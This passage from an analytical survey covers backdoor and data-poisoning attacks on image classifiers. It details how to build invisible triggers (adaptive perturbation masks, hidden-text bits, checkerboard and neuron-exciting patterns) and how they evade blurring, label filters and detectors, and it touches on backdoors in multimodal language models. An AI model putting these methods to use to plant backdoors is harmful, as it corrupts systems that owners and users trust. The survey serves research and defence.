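They attacked five pairs of classes, one at a time, and averaged the results. Some pairs looked alike, such as "keep right" relabelled as "keep left", and others did not, such as "no entry" relabelled as "ahead only". For each pair they added the mask to images of the source class, relabelled them as the target class and put them in the training set.

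In the easier scenario, the victim trains on both sets and the attacker can use all of that data. In the harder one, the victim trains on the large set and the attacker has only the small one. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network in either scenario. To compute the adaptive mask, the attacker trains a surrogate model, a smaller network of a different design, on the available data.

These are the success rates, in per cent, for victims who trained from scratch, with both masks limited to 10 levels:

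| Poisoned images | Adaptive, no access to the data | Static, no access | Adaptive, with access | Static, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.13 | 22.02 | 94.84 | 72.14 |
| 6,000 | 90.61 | 48.02 | 96.58 | 62.86 |
| 8,000 | 89.13 | 54.48 | 97.15 | 93.21 |
| 10,000 | 91.6 | 50.85 | 97.64 | 88.22 |

Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than half a percentage point with the adaptive mask and by at most one point with the static mask.

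Without access to the victim's data, the adaptive attack's success rate was about six points lower at 10,000 images, and the static attack's was 37 points lower. The static results also vary erratically. With access, the success rate was higher at 4,000 images than at 6,000, and higher at 8,000 than at 10,000. The paper's text gives 88.22% as the static mask's best result, but its table lists 93.21%. Because averages over five pairs vary this much, a gap of a few points between the two masks means little, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

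### Why the network learns the adaptive mask more easily

In the two-pixel example, the adaptive mask moved the first image from −10 to about the boundary before any poisoning. A network trained on this image with the target label needs only a slight adjustment to fit it. A grid of dots does not move images toward the boundary in this way, so the network has to learn to detect the grid and connect it to the target class.

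The network can also fit the false labels by memorising the poisoned pictures, without learning the trigger. Liao and colleagues say this is why the static mask performed poorly when the attacker had no access to the data. The network must be trained on many different pictures containing the grid before relying on the grid becomes the easiest way to fit the labels.

The attacker's small set holds on average only about 550 images of any one class, and many of those are altered copies of the same photograph. To produce 10,000 poisoned images of one source class, the researchers must have used each picture about 18 times. They don't explain how. A network trained repeatedly on the same 550 pictures can easily memorise them, whereas the adaptive mask leaves it little to learn.

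When the victim trains from scratch, the new network has no class boundaries yet. The attacker computes the mask on the surrogate, so the head start depends on the victim's network coming to respond to the mask in a similar way. The transfer between networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured makes this plausible, as does a second set of experiments on the traffic signs.

In the update attacks, the victim already has a trained network and updates it on new data, and the attacker inserts 4 to 10 poisoned images into each batch of 128. With ten per batch and no access to the training data, the adaptive mask succeeded 93.12% of the time when the attacker computed it on a surrogate network and 95.19% when the attacker had the victim's actual network. The static mask reached 80.64% in the same setting, much better than in training from scratch, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points.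 If the attacker stops poisoning batches, later updates on clean data gradually erase the backdoor.

Phan, Xie and colleagues, in *Invisible and Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Compressed Deep Neural Networks* (2022), tested whether this head start matters more in a network with little capacity to learn a new trigger. They removed many of a trained network's weights, as engineers do to fit a model onto a small device, and planted a backdoor while retraining the rest. On traffic signs, with half the weights removed, a random pattern worked 98.20% of the time and a universal perturbation 99.92%. With 99% removed, the random pattern fell to 47.52%, while the universal perturbation still reached 98.85%. Both patterns had the same limit of 8 levels, so the difference comes from their direction.

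### The "around 1%" in the abstract

The experiments on training from scratch don't support the 2018 abstract's claim of a success rate above 90% with "a small injection rate (around 1%)", even for an attacker who knows neither the data nor the model. The researchers added between 1.7% and 4.7% as many poisoned images as clean ones. The attacker without access to the data first passed 90% success with 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8%.

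The nearest match is the 1.4% rate that the researchers report for the updating experiments. They put six poisoned images in each of 250 batches, or 1,500 in total, which is 1.4% of the 105,867 images available for the update. But they measured the result after those 250 batches, when the network had seen only about 32,000 images, so about 4.7% of the images it had learned from were poisoned. The abstract of the 2020 version replaces the figure with "a small injection rate".

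### Can anyone see or remove the masks?

Liao and colleagues judged the masks hardly noticeable by eye but ran no tests with viewers. They compared images with and without the mask using perceptual hashing, the 64-bit fingerprint described earlier. To compare attacks of similar strength, they used a static mask of 10 levels and an adaptive mask of 6, which had worked about equally well. The similarity was 99.5% for the static mask and 99.1% for the adaptive one, so on average fewer than one of the 64 bits changed. This is weak evidence that the masks are invisible, because a perceptual hash is supposed to ignore small edits.

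They also compared the high frequencies, the fine detail in an image, of the two masks. The averages were almost the same, but the static mask's values varied about eight times as much. A regular grid concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, where a program might look for it.

A defender could also guess the static mask, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*. For blocks from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 and brightness steps from 1 to 10, there are only 2,030 combinations of size, position and step, and a computer could test each on a few clean images. An adaptive mask can't be described by so few numbers, but they object that it takes a lot of computation and that the attacker needs a new one for each pair of source and target classes.

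Blurring the test images was a useful defence against only one of the two masks. When the researchers applied a 5 × 5 Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, the adaptive mask's success rate fell by 34.6%, while the static mask's hardly changed. The filter reduced accuracy on clean signs by about 1%.

The researchers explain the adaptive result by saying that blurring destroys the mask's fine structure, so the mask no longer pushes images towards the boundary. The static result is harder to understand. Blurring a grid that raises one pixel in four by 10 levels leaves an almost even brightening of about 2.5 levels. Perhaps the networks had learned to respond partly to that brightening, but the researchers did not test this. Random noise of up to 20 levels per pixel did little harm to either mask, presumably because it averages out over many pixels.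 An attacker who expects blurring can prepare by blurring the poisoned images before adding them to the training set.

Wang and colleagues built that precaution into a trigger that needs no surrogate model. They raise or lower each pixel value by a small amount m at random, but make the same random choice for a whole square of neighbouring pixels so that blurring doesn't cancel it, and mirror the pattern so that it survives flipping. They calculated how strong the pattern must be by analysing a single artificial neuron. If the pattern covers M pixel values, the evidence for it grows in proportion to m√M, so a pattern that covers four times as many values can be half as strong. They used m = 4 on CIFAR-10 and m = 3 on Belgian traffic signs of 224 × 224 pixels. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the success rate ranged from 95% to 99%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 2.4 percentage points.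 Their attacker runs the whole training process, so the results don't show how well a random pattern would work for someone with only a small, repetitive set of pictures, the situation in which the static grid had failed.

### Later triggers made from universal perturbations

*AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) also used targeted universal perturbations as triggers, in order to evade backdoor detectors. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time. The detectors caught about 37% of the poisoned models and less than 29% of the poisoned images, compared with every model with a patch backdoor and more than 80% of the images with a patch.

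*Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) applies the method to video and to poisoned examples that keep their true labels. Its trigger is computed to push every other class towards the target, and a second perturbation makes the poisoned examples harder to recognise by their real content. *IU* (2026) extends invisible perturbations to attacks that control all of a model's classes at once. An earlier method needed visible triggers for such attacks.

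The more strongly a trigger pushes images towards the target class, the less clear it is that the attack depends on a backdoor. A strong enough universal perturbation fools networks that nobody has tampered with. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, tested this for ADBA, an earlier attack on knowledge distillation, the practice of training a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". When they added ADBA's trigger to CIFAR-10 images, a clean teacher assigned 94.41% of them to the target class, and clean students trained in the standard way did so for 95% to 96%. Planting the backdoor raised the teacher's figure only to 97.64%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 90.63% to 73.75%. On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, though, the same method's trigger had almost no effect on clean networks.

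Wang and Zhao propose calling a trigger "weak" if adding it to images raises a clean network's rate of target answers by no more than a small margin, typically ten percentage points. A trigger that works after the attack shows that the attacker planted a backdoor only if it was weak on the clean network. Their own trigger produced the target answer 4.89% of the time on the clean teacher network and 99.97% after they retrained that network on poisoned images at a very low learning rate.

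With a limit of 10, the adaptive mask of 2018 succeeds 1.6% of the time before poisoning and more than 90% after it, so most of its success comes from the backdoor. That would not be true at a limit of 40. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) likewise reports low success for perturbations computed without access to the victim's model when the training data isn't poisoned. Phan and colleagues don't report what their trigger does to a network before retraining, so it is unclear how much of their 98.85% success rate comes from a backdoor.

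A defender who removes the poisoned images from a training set is still exposed to a perturbation that fools clean models. Retraining on perturbed images with correct labels helps only partly. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on their most vulnerable network, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) call their method a backdoor although it does not alter the training data. They add one universal perturbation to the images a model receives, which sets up a harmful response that a trigger in the accompanying text can activate later.

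Universal perturbations can also help detect backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) use 300 clean images to compute one from the suspect model, then add it to each image they want to check. A clean image's label usually changes, but an image with a trigger keeps the target label because the trigger affects the model more strongly than the perturbation does. They report detection rates above 99.6% on three datasets. Their experiments varied the trigger's size, pattern and transparency. A trigger that is itself a faint universal perturbation might be easier to disrupt, and therefore harder to detect with this method.

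### Thousands of signs under the wrong name

The masks hide the trigger in each poisoned image, but the attack needs thousands of such images, all with the same false label. In the scenario without access to the data, the victim's 211,734 images come to about 4,900 per class. For a target class of average size, the poisoned share (the class poisoning ratio, in the terms of Guo and colleagues) would be:

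| Poisoned images | Share of the whole training set | Share of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.9% | 45% |
| 6,000 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 8,000 | 3.6% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 67% |

With access to the data, the clean classes average about 5,500 images, and the last column would range from 42% to 65%. Real classes differ in size, so the share for a particular target could be higher or lower.

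The 115 photos that Chen and colleagues poisoned made up about a fifth of an average target's pictures. Here, wrong signs rival or outnumber the right ones in the target class. Someone who opens the "ahead only" folder expects white arrows on blue discs, but up to two in three pictures show a red "no entry" sign. At 10,000 poisoned images, even a random sample of 50 pictures from the whole set has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Mislabeling between similar signs, such as "keep right" and "keep left", would take a closer look to spot.

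A program could also detect that the target class had grown to about three times its normal size. If the attacker did reuse each picture about 18 times, the program could find many identical files in the folder.

Liao and colleagues considered whether a defender could detect the attack by counting the images in each class, but argued that the defender would have to know the proper proportions and that an attacker can limit the number of poisoned images. They did not discuss having a person look through the training images, although they did suggest that people could label the images the finished model receives and check for too many mistakes in favour of one class. For future work, they suggested that defenders might look for two separate clusters among the network's internal representations of the target class, and that attackers might use steganography, which hides messages in images. Others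 soon did so by overwriting the lowest binary digit of pixel values.

Poisoning an update takes fewer images than poisoning the original training set, but the wrong labels are just as concentrated in the target class. The first 250 batches contain about 32,000 images, including about 740 from an average class. At six poisoned images per batch, the attacker adds 1,500 images to the target class, about twice the number of genuine ones.

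## The objection that the labels give the attack away, 2018 to 2019

A cartoon blended in at 0.02 or a mask of 10 levels is hard to see, but both attacks still file pictures under the wrong name. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, three researchers at MIT, argued that the wrong names expose such attacks however well the trigger is hidden. They reworked the paper in 2019 as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The argument goes like this:

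- Someone will look at the poisoned images. In a security-critical application, the owner of the data will at least run a crude filter over it and check by hand whatever the filter picks out. The filter will pick out poisoned images because their labels don't fit.
- A person who looks at a poisoned image will see that its label is wrong.
- Wrong labels look suspicious, so the owner will investigate further and may uncover the attack.

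If this is right, hiding the trigger is not enough to hide the attack. The poisoned images must also appear to match their labels, a property Turner and colleagues call label consistency.

They tested the filter and whether an attacker needs false labels. They assumed that data owners check outliers by hand, but gave no evidence for this.

### The filtering experiment

Turner and colleagues used the BadNets attack to poison 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a small black-and-white patch in the corner as the trigger. Then they trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 clean images, few enough for an owner to check one by one or get from a trusted source.

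They ran this classifier on the whole poisoned training set and recorded the probability it gave to each image's label. A photo of a truck labelled "bird" should score low, because the classifier recognises the truck. Most of the poisoned images did get a probability near zero. (The 2019 version ranks images by their loss instead. For the usual classification loss, −log p, this gives the same order.)

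The researchers then looked at the 300 images with the lowest probabilities. More than 20 of them were poisoned and clearly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average, so the filter did over 30 times better than chance.

Still, about 280 of the 300 images had not been poisoned. A classifier trained on only 1,024 images makes many mistakes, and real datasets contain many unusual photographs. In a similar test with 75 poisoned images, most of the 20 images ranked most suspicious were also unpoisoned.

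The inspection also left almost 80 poisoned images in the training set. That is enough for the attack to work, since Turner and colleagues found in a separate experiment that about 75 relabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, could plant a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. An owner who deleted only the 20 bad images would probably still end up with a backdoored model. The filter protects the owner only if finding 20 wrong labels prompts a search for the rest.

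### The same attack with true labels

The simplest way for an attacker to avoid the objection is to put the patch only on images that already belong to the target class, so that no label has to change. Turner and colleagues tried this for each of the ten classes, poisoning between 20 and all 5,000 of the class's images.

The attack had little effect with fewer than 300 poisoned images. With 1,250, a quarter of the images in the class, its success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

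The reason is that the picture already predicts its label, as with stickers on correctly labelled speed-limit signs. With the usual loss, each training step pushes up the score of an image's label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose a half-trained network gives a patched bird photo p = 0.99 for "bird". The weights that respond to the patch then get a push of only 0.01. A truck photo with the same patch and the label "bird" might start at p = 0.01, which makes the push 0.99, or 99 times as strong.

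Attacks with true labels face a further difficulty at test time. To make the network classify a truck as a bird, the patch must outweigh the strong evidence for "truck" in the rest of the image. False labels train the network on this conflict, but with true labels the patch appears only on images of birds during training and never has to outweigh the features of another class.

Later measurements support this. *Narcissus* (2022), which introduces a clean-label attack that uses a surrogate model to optimise its trigger, also reports results for the BadNets patch and Blend with true and with false labels at the same poisoning rate (25 images on CIFAR-10). Keeping the labels true lowered the success rate of these two attacks by more than 76%.

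### Making the pictures harder to classify

Turner and colleagues' remedy is to alter the target-class images so that the label is harder to predict from their content, though a person would still agree with it. They then add the patch without changing the label, so the network needs the patch to classify these images correctly.

They altered the images in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn lists of numbers into realistic pictures. The attacker finds the lists that reproduce a bird and, say, a horse, moves a fifth of the way from the first to the second, and generates the picture at that point. The other trains a separate classifier and computes the small change to the image that most increases the classifier's loss. They capped the Euclidean length of this change at 300, which is about five levels per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of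 a CIFAR-10 image.

The computed changes worked better. With 75 poisoned images, the success rate passed 50% for half the classes. When the researchers removed the patch from the poisoned images, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the patch.

They suggest that the generated pictures worked less well because they were blurry. A blurry bird is hard to recognise, but it contains little evidence for any other class, so even a weak link between patch and label is enough to fit it. The computed changes add features of a wrong class, so the link must be strong enough to outweigh them. Similarly, a little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot ruined it.

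Turner and colleagues accepted that the filter can still flag these images, but relied on the person checking them to find nothing wrong. Among the 20 poisoned images that the filter ranked most suspicious, they found none that was clearly mislabelled, though many of the generated ones were badly distorted. They judged the images themselves and did not test them on other viewers.

An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to classify. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tests the *Narcissus* trigger on 25 images from one CIFAR-10 class. The attack succeeded 13.06% of the time with easy images, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones. Because the trigger and the number of images stayed the same, this is better evidence for the explanation than the results with altered images, whose pixels also changed in other ways.

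### Why a better-hidden trigger doesn't help

Lowering the blend ratio α makes a poisoned image look more like the original photo, which makes its false label easier to notice. At α = 1 the image shows only the cartoon trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the label "bird", whereas at α = 0.02 it clearly shows a truck but is still labelled "bird".

This applies to the filter as well as to human viewers. A classifier trained on clean images will classify a faintly marked truck as a truck and give "bird" a low probability. A trigger that pushes images toward the target class could raise that probability, but the adaptive mask of Liao and colleagues rarely changed the prediction of a network without a backdoor.

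An invisible trigger does change what an inspector might conclude. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the 20 bad images all had the same patch in the corner, which looks like sabotage. Without a visible patch, they would look like ordinary labelling mistakes, and the inspector might correct them without investigating further. Each correction would still hurt the attacker, because a triggered truck labelled "truck" teaches the network to ignore the trigger. An inspector who noticed that all the mistakes were in one class would also have a reason to keep looking.

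*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that in invisible attacks generally, the attacker may change the images only imperceptibly but can change the labels at will. Some attacks leave the training images unchanged. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker picks training images from outside the target class and changes only their labels. At test time, a trigger function takes an image and its true class and produces an altered image that the model assigns to the target class. Inspecting the training images alone could not reveal this attack, because the false labels are its only trace in the training data.

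Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, tried a compromise in which the attacker adds the trigger to many images but relabels only some of them. A classifier trained on clean data estimates how much each image already resembles the target class. The attacker relabels an image with a probability of about 60% if it has no resemblance to the target class, and about 20% if it is halfway there. The trigger should then make the model only slightly prefer the target class, which helps the attack avoid the many automatic detectors that look for suspiciously certain models. Peng and colleagues also expect human inspectors to find it harder to connect the trigger with the target class, because many triggered images keep their true labels. But more than half of the triggered images that look nothing like the target class are still given its label, so the method reduces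 the number of false labels without eliminating them.

### Does anyone look?

The weakest part of Turner and colleagues' argument is the assumption that someone checks the data. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) reply that training sets are usually enormous and that examining one closely is "laborious for humans". They add that it is hard to notice anything odd about their poisoned images.

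Li and colleagues' remark about odd images concerns only the trigger. They also relabel their poisoned images to the target class, and anyone who compared the pictures with the labels could notice that. Their point about labour is stronger, but it applies to checking every image by hand. Turner and colleagues' filter cut 50,000 images down to 300, which take a few minutes to look through. The reply therefore holds only if people don't run such filters, or if the filters stop working on larger and messier datasets. Both may well be true. The filter experiment covered one dataset with ten very different classes, and later work on automatic label checks gives a fuller picture than a test with 100 poisoned images can.

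Some training sets are also small enough to check by hand. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) considers the common practice of downloading a network already trained on a large dataset and adapting it with a small set of pictures from the web. In the experiments, the target class had 800 clean images and the attacker added 100 more, and one person could check all 900 in an afternoon. Saha and colleagues accept the objection for this reason, and note that a victim can find and remove mislabelled images by relabelling the downloaded data.

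Their own attack hides the trigger and keeps the labels true. The attacker starts with a target-class photo and changes each pixel by at most 16 levels, until the downloaded network's internal features for the photo resemble those of a source-class photo with the trigger patch pasted on. A person still sees an ordinary picture of the target class. The victim does not see the patch until the attacker uses it. In one experiment, a patch covering less than 2% of the image cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%. The attacker must know the features of the network that the victim will adapt, which is realistic when many people download the same one.

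Wrong labels are harder to spot in images of similar road signs or strangers' faces, but they can be obvious in text as well as in images. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

### When the victim receives only a model

The objection does not apply if the victim never sees the poisoned data, as in the original BadNets scenario. Li and colleagues give the example of a company that orders a face-recognition system for its doors from a dishonest cloud service and receives only the finished model.

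An invisible trigger is then useful only later, when someone presents it to the system and an administrator might see the input. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for hiding the trigger. But an administrator who compares the input with the system's answer will still find a mismatch, because the photo shows one person and the system reports another. Hiding the trigger therefore helps most when people see the inputs but don't compare them with the answers.

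### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers largely accept the objection. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists ways of hiding a trigger, including warped images and learned trigger generators, and concludes that attacks with false labels can still be detected because the labels don't match the images. *HalluProbe* (2026) and *NT-ML* (2025) describe clean-label attacks as stealthier but weaker, and *HalluProbe* adds that filters for inconsistent labels work less well on them.

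Attacks with false labels can need much less poisoned data than attacks with true ones. For language models, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports 90% success at a poisoning rate of 0.145% with false labels and 1.5% with true ones. The figures come from different attacks on text, so the tenfold gap is only a rough guide for images.

Attackers who keep the labels true now usually make up for it with extra preparation. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, prepare by choosing which images to poison. They train a trial network and count how often it "forgets" each image, meaning that it classifies the image correctly and later gets it wrong. They also favour images that the network confuses with many different classes. These are success rates, in per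 cent, on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned and every label true:

| Trigger | Random images | Often-forgotten images | Best selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 37.24 | 71.74 | 82.13 |
| Blend | 53.41 | 71.05 | 84.88 |
| Fewer shades of blue | 1.37 | 74.39 | 82.54 |
| Fewer shades of every colour | 1.16 | 78.10 | 83.88 |

The last two triggers reduce the number of colour levels in the image, which is much harder to notice than a patch. They hardly work with random images, so the faintest triggers gain the most from hard images.

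Other attackers optimise the trigger with a surrogate model, and how hard the images are to classify also predicts when this works. Xiang and colleagues studied training sets enlarged with AI-generated images. They found that existing clean-label triggers work less well on generated images, and explained this by measuring a clean network's confidence in the true label after the attacker adds the trigger. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photos, average confidence was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones, so the generated images were still easier to classify. On a set of pet photos, the gap was only 0.01. Their attack puts the trigger into the image generator's internal representation and raised the success rate by 46.43% on average.

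Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, design a trigger without training a network or looking at any data first. They argue that when the labels are correct, the trigger must compete with the real features of the target class. They therefore want a pattern that differs as much as possible from natural photos, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Among patterns with pixel values from −1 to 1, they look for the one with the largest sum of squared differences between neighbours. Each pair contributes at most (1 − (−1))² = 4, when one value is 1 and the other is −1, and only a checkerboard achieves this for every pair. The attacker raises one pixel by 10 levels, lowers the next by 10, and so on.

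They compared this with seven earlier clean-label attacks under the same limit on pixel changes. Success rates are again in per cent:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Checkerboard | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72 | 10.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.39 | 11.42 |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 100 | 47.82 |
| ImageNet-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.76 | 57.68 |

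Turner and colleagues' attack had a success rate of only 0.57% on CIFAR-10 in this comparison. The *Narcissus* attack reached 0.53%, although it had reached 56.16% with 25 random images in *Wicked Oddities*. The earlier attacks evidently depend heavily on their settings, and the limits here were tight. Networks without a backdoor assigned at most 5.20% of checkerboard images to the target class, so nearly all of the checkerboard's success came from the poisoning.

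The results suggest that on small images, an attacker can keep the true labels and still need only a few poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned picture gave a success rate of 74.41%. The attack worked less well on a transformer, a different type of network, where 20 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of only 35.77%. Large photographs also required more poisoning. On ImageNet-100, the attacker had to alter 520 of the target class's 1,300 pictures, and the success rate fell to 59.23% when only 460 were poisoned.

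## Triggers hidden by steganography and regularisation, 2019 to 2020

About a year after Liao and colleagues suggested hiding triggers with steganography, Li and colleagues used it to write a line of text into the least significant bits of an image's pixel values. Their paper also describes an attack that computes a small trigger to excite one specific neuron in the network.

Both attacks retrain a working network on a mix of clean images and triggered, relabelled ones. To use the hidden text, the attacker needs images like those in the original training set. The computed trigger requires only the network, because the attacker can reconstruct usable training images from the network itself.

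### Writing a text into the lowest bits

A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits. The value 138 is 10001010. (Li and colleagues' example prints it as 10000110, which is 134.) The rightmost bit is worth only 1, so flipping it changes 138 to 139, a difference too small to see. Least-significant-bit embedding overwrites these rightmost bits, one after another, with the bits of a message.

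The message in most of the experiments was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times. ASCII, the standard code for characters, gives each letter eight bits, and the code for "A" is 01000001, so the message begins 0, 1, 0. Suppose the first three values in an image are 138, 200 and 57. In binary, 138 already ends in 0 and stays as it is, 200 becomes 201 so that it ends in 1, and 57 becomes 56 so that it ends in 0.

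The 500 characters take up 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 lowest bits. The text fills all of them, and the remaining 928 bits go into the second-lowest bit of the first 928 values. The lowest bit is worth 1 level and the second-lowest is worth 2, so no value changes by more than 3 levels, and about 70% change by at most 1. Liao and colleagues' masks changed values by up to 10 levels.

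Li and colleagues allow up to four layers of bits, so an image of this size can hold at most 1,536 characters and each value can change by at most 15 levels. The 500 characters don't fit into an MNIST digit within that limit, because a 28 × 28 greyscale scan has only 784 values and 4,000 bits would need more than five layers. The researchers may have stored the scans as colour images with three values per pixel, which would reduce the text to two layers, but they don't explain.

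### Why a network can learn the hidden text

Li and colleagues expected the attack to work because neural networks were already good at spotting images with messages hidden in their lowest bits. Detecting the trigger is easier than detecting hidden messages in general, because every poisoned image carries the same message in the same place.

Averaged over many poisoned images, this repetition makes the text act like a fixed mask that adds or subtracts half a level at each of the 3,072 places. A pixel value in an ordinary photo is about as likely to be odd as even. Overwriting its lowest bit with a 1 leaves an odd value alone and raises an even value by 1, so the value rises by half a level on average. Overwriting it with a 0 lowers the value by half a level on average. Overwriting the second-lowest bit shifts the value by a whole level on average.

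The network can add up these tiny shifts over the whole image, as it can with a faintly blended cartoon. The pattern's total strength can be roughly measured by the square root of the sum of the squared average shifts. A text of 200 characters covers 1,600 places at half a level each, which gives √(1,600 × 0.25) = 20. A text of 500 characters gives about 41 and one of 600 about 50, mostly because the extra characters go into the second layer, where each bit causes a larger shift.

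On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, the network needed 300 epochs of retraining to learn a 200-character trigger text but only 11 to learn a 600-character one. Longer texts also raised the success rate, but they made the poisoned images slightly less similar to the originals.

### How well the hidden text worked

Each of these backdoors has one source class and one target class, so the hidden text makes a network misread only one class, such as the 4s. On MNIST, Li and colleagues trained a model for each of the 90 pairs of source and target digits. Most attacks worked well, but hidden text turned a 2 into a 6 only 68.22% of the time. In the worst case, accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.5% to 96.19%, whereas BadNets lowered it by at most 0.17 points in a similar test. The researchers suggest that some classes lie further apart inside the pretrained network, which makes a shortcut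 between them harder to create, and that a longer text would compensate.

On CIFAR-10, the attack had a high reported success rate for all 90 pairs of source and target classes. Poisoning 4% of the source class (200 images, or 0.4% of the training set) was enough for a 96.6% success rate. On traffic signs, reaching 95.11% required poisoning 22% of the source class.

The traffic-sign experiments include a useful control. Li and colleagues relabelled the same kind of images but hid no text in them:

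| Relabelling | Success with hidden text | Success with false labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as speed limit | 92.59% | 0% |
| Warning sign as stop | 98.89% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit as warning | 96.41% | 0% |

The false labels alone had almost no effect, so the networks must have learned to respond to the text. The researchers did not test hidden text with true labels, but Turner and colleagues' results with the BadNets patch suggest that the networks would have learned very little from that combination.

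On one pair of digits, the hidden text was easier to learn than BadNets' single bright pixel but harder than its small pattern. The pixel needed 80 epochs with half the source class poisoned. With a tenth poisoned, the text needed 20 epochs and the pattern needed 5. All three attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time.

### A small trigger that excites one neuron

An attacker who hides a text in an image can choose any message, but the network has to learn to recognise it from scratch. The 2017 Trojaning attack avoids this by computing a trigger that already strongly activates part of a trained network, so retraining only has to connect that response to the target class. Li and colleagues wanted to keep this method but make its conspicuous triggers harder to see.

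Li and colleagues first choose a neuron to excite. In their network, ResNet-18, the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Those outputs are never negative, so the neuron with the largest weight for the target class raises that class's score most for each unit of extra activity. If three neurons have weights of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7 for "cat", an attacker aiming at "cat" should excite the one with 1.5. They found that exciting one neuron was enough, and that exciting several at once was difficult.

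The trigger α starts as random noise α₀. An algorithm then adjusts it to minimise

θ · ‖A(α)[I] − c · A(α₀)[I]‖₂ + λ · ‖α‖ₚ

Here A(α)[I] is the activity of the chosen neuron when the network receives the trigger. The first term is small when that activity is c times what the original noise produced, and the researchers set c to 10. The last term, the regularisation penalty, grows with the size of the trigger. The weights θ and λ set the relative importance of the two terms.

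The terms conflict, because a larger trigger activates the neuron more easily. Li and colleagues therefore run the optimisation in two phases. For about 2,000 steps, it mainly raises the neuron's activity, and the trigger grows. They then cut θ to a value such as 0.001, so that the optimisation mainly shrinks the trigger, and reduce the step size so that it doesn't undo the gain in activity. The optimisation stops when the trigger is small enough.

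What "small" means depends on the penalty:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. It produces a faint noise over the whole image.
- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. An algorithm can't reduce a count smoothly, so the researchers repeatedly work out which pixel contributes least to the neuron's activity, freeze it, and continue until only a few pixels are left.
- The L∞ norm is the maximum pixel change. Penalising only the largest entry makes the optimisation swing back and forth between two poor solutions. They instead penalise every entry above a limit, and multiply the limit by 0.9 each time all the entries fit under it.

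Once the trigger is finished, the attacker adds it to images from any class, relabels them as the target class and retrains the model. In an example on CIFAR-10, the optimisation raised the neuron's activity from 1.09 to 3.49 under the L2 penalty and from 0.30 to 1.09 under the L0 penalty, well short of the tenfold goal. On 10,000 test images, adding a trigger roughly tripled the neuron's activity, which was enough for the attack to work.

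### Success rates and similarity scores

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the L2 trigger succeeded 96.44% of the time, the L∞ trigger 99.50% and the L0 trigger 99.77%, compared with 100% for the Trojaning attack. Clean accuracy was about 91% for all four, down from 92.48%. This L2 trigger had an L2 norm of 20, but triggers with a norm below 5 also succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. Networks learned L0 triggers within a few epochs but needed more than ten to learn L2 triggers.

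Traffic signs were harder. On ResNet-18, an L2 trigger passed 80% only when its length exceeded 9. A smaller network with a different design learned a trigger of length 1 at 91.92%, with 10% of the data poisoned, so these thresholds reflect the particular set-up more than the trigger.

Li and colleagues measured invisibility with LPIPS and PASS, which is SSIM computed after aligning the triggered image with the original. A higher PASS and a lower LPIPS mean a closer match.

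| Trigger | CIFAR-10, PASS | CIFAR-10, LPIPS | Traffic signs, PASS | Traffic signs, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 | 0.9909 | 0.0063 |
| BadNets, pattern | 0.9714 | 0.0238 | 0.9695 | 0.0214 |
| Hidden text, 500 characters | 0.9997 | 0.00014 | 0.9997 | 0.00012 |
| Trojaning attack | 0.9610 | 0.0414 | 0.8920 | 0.0321 |
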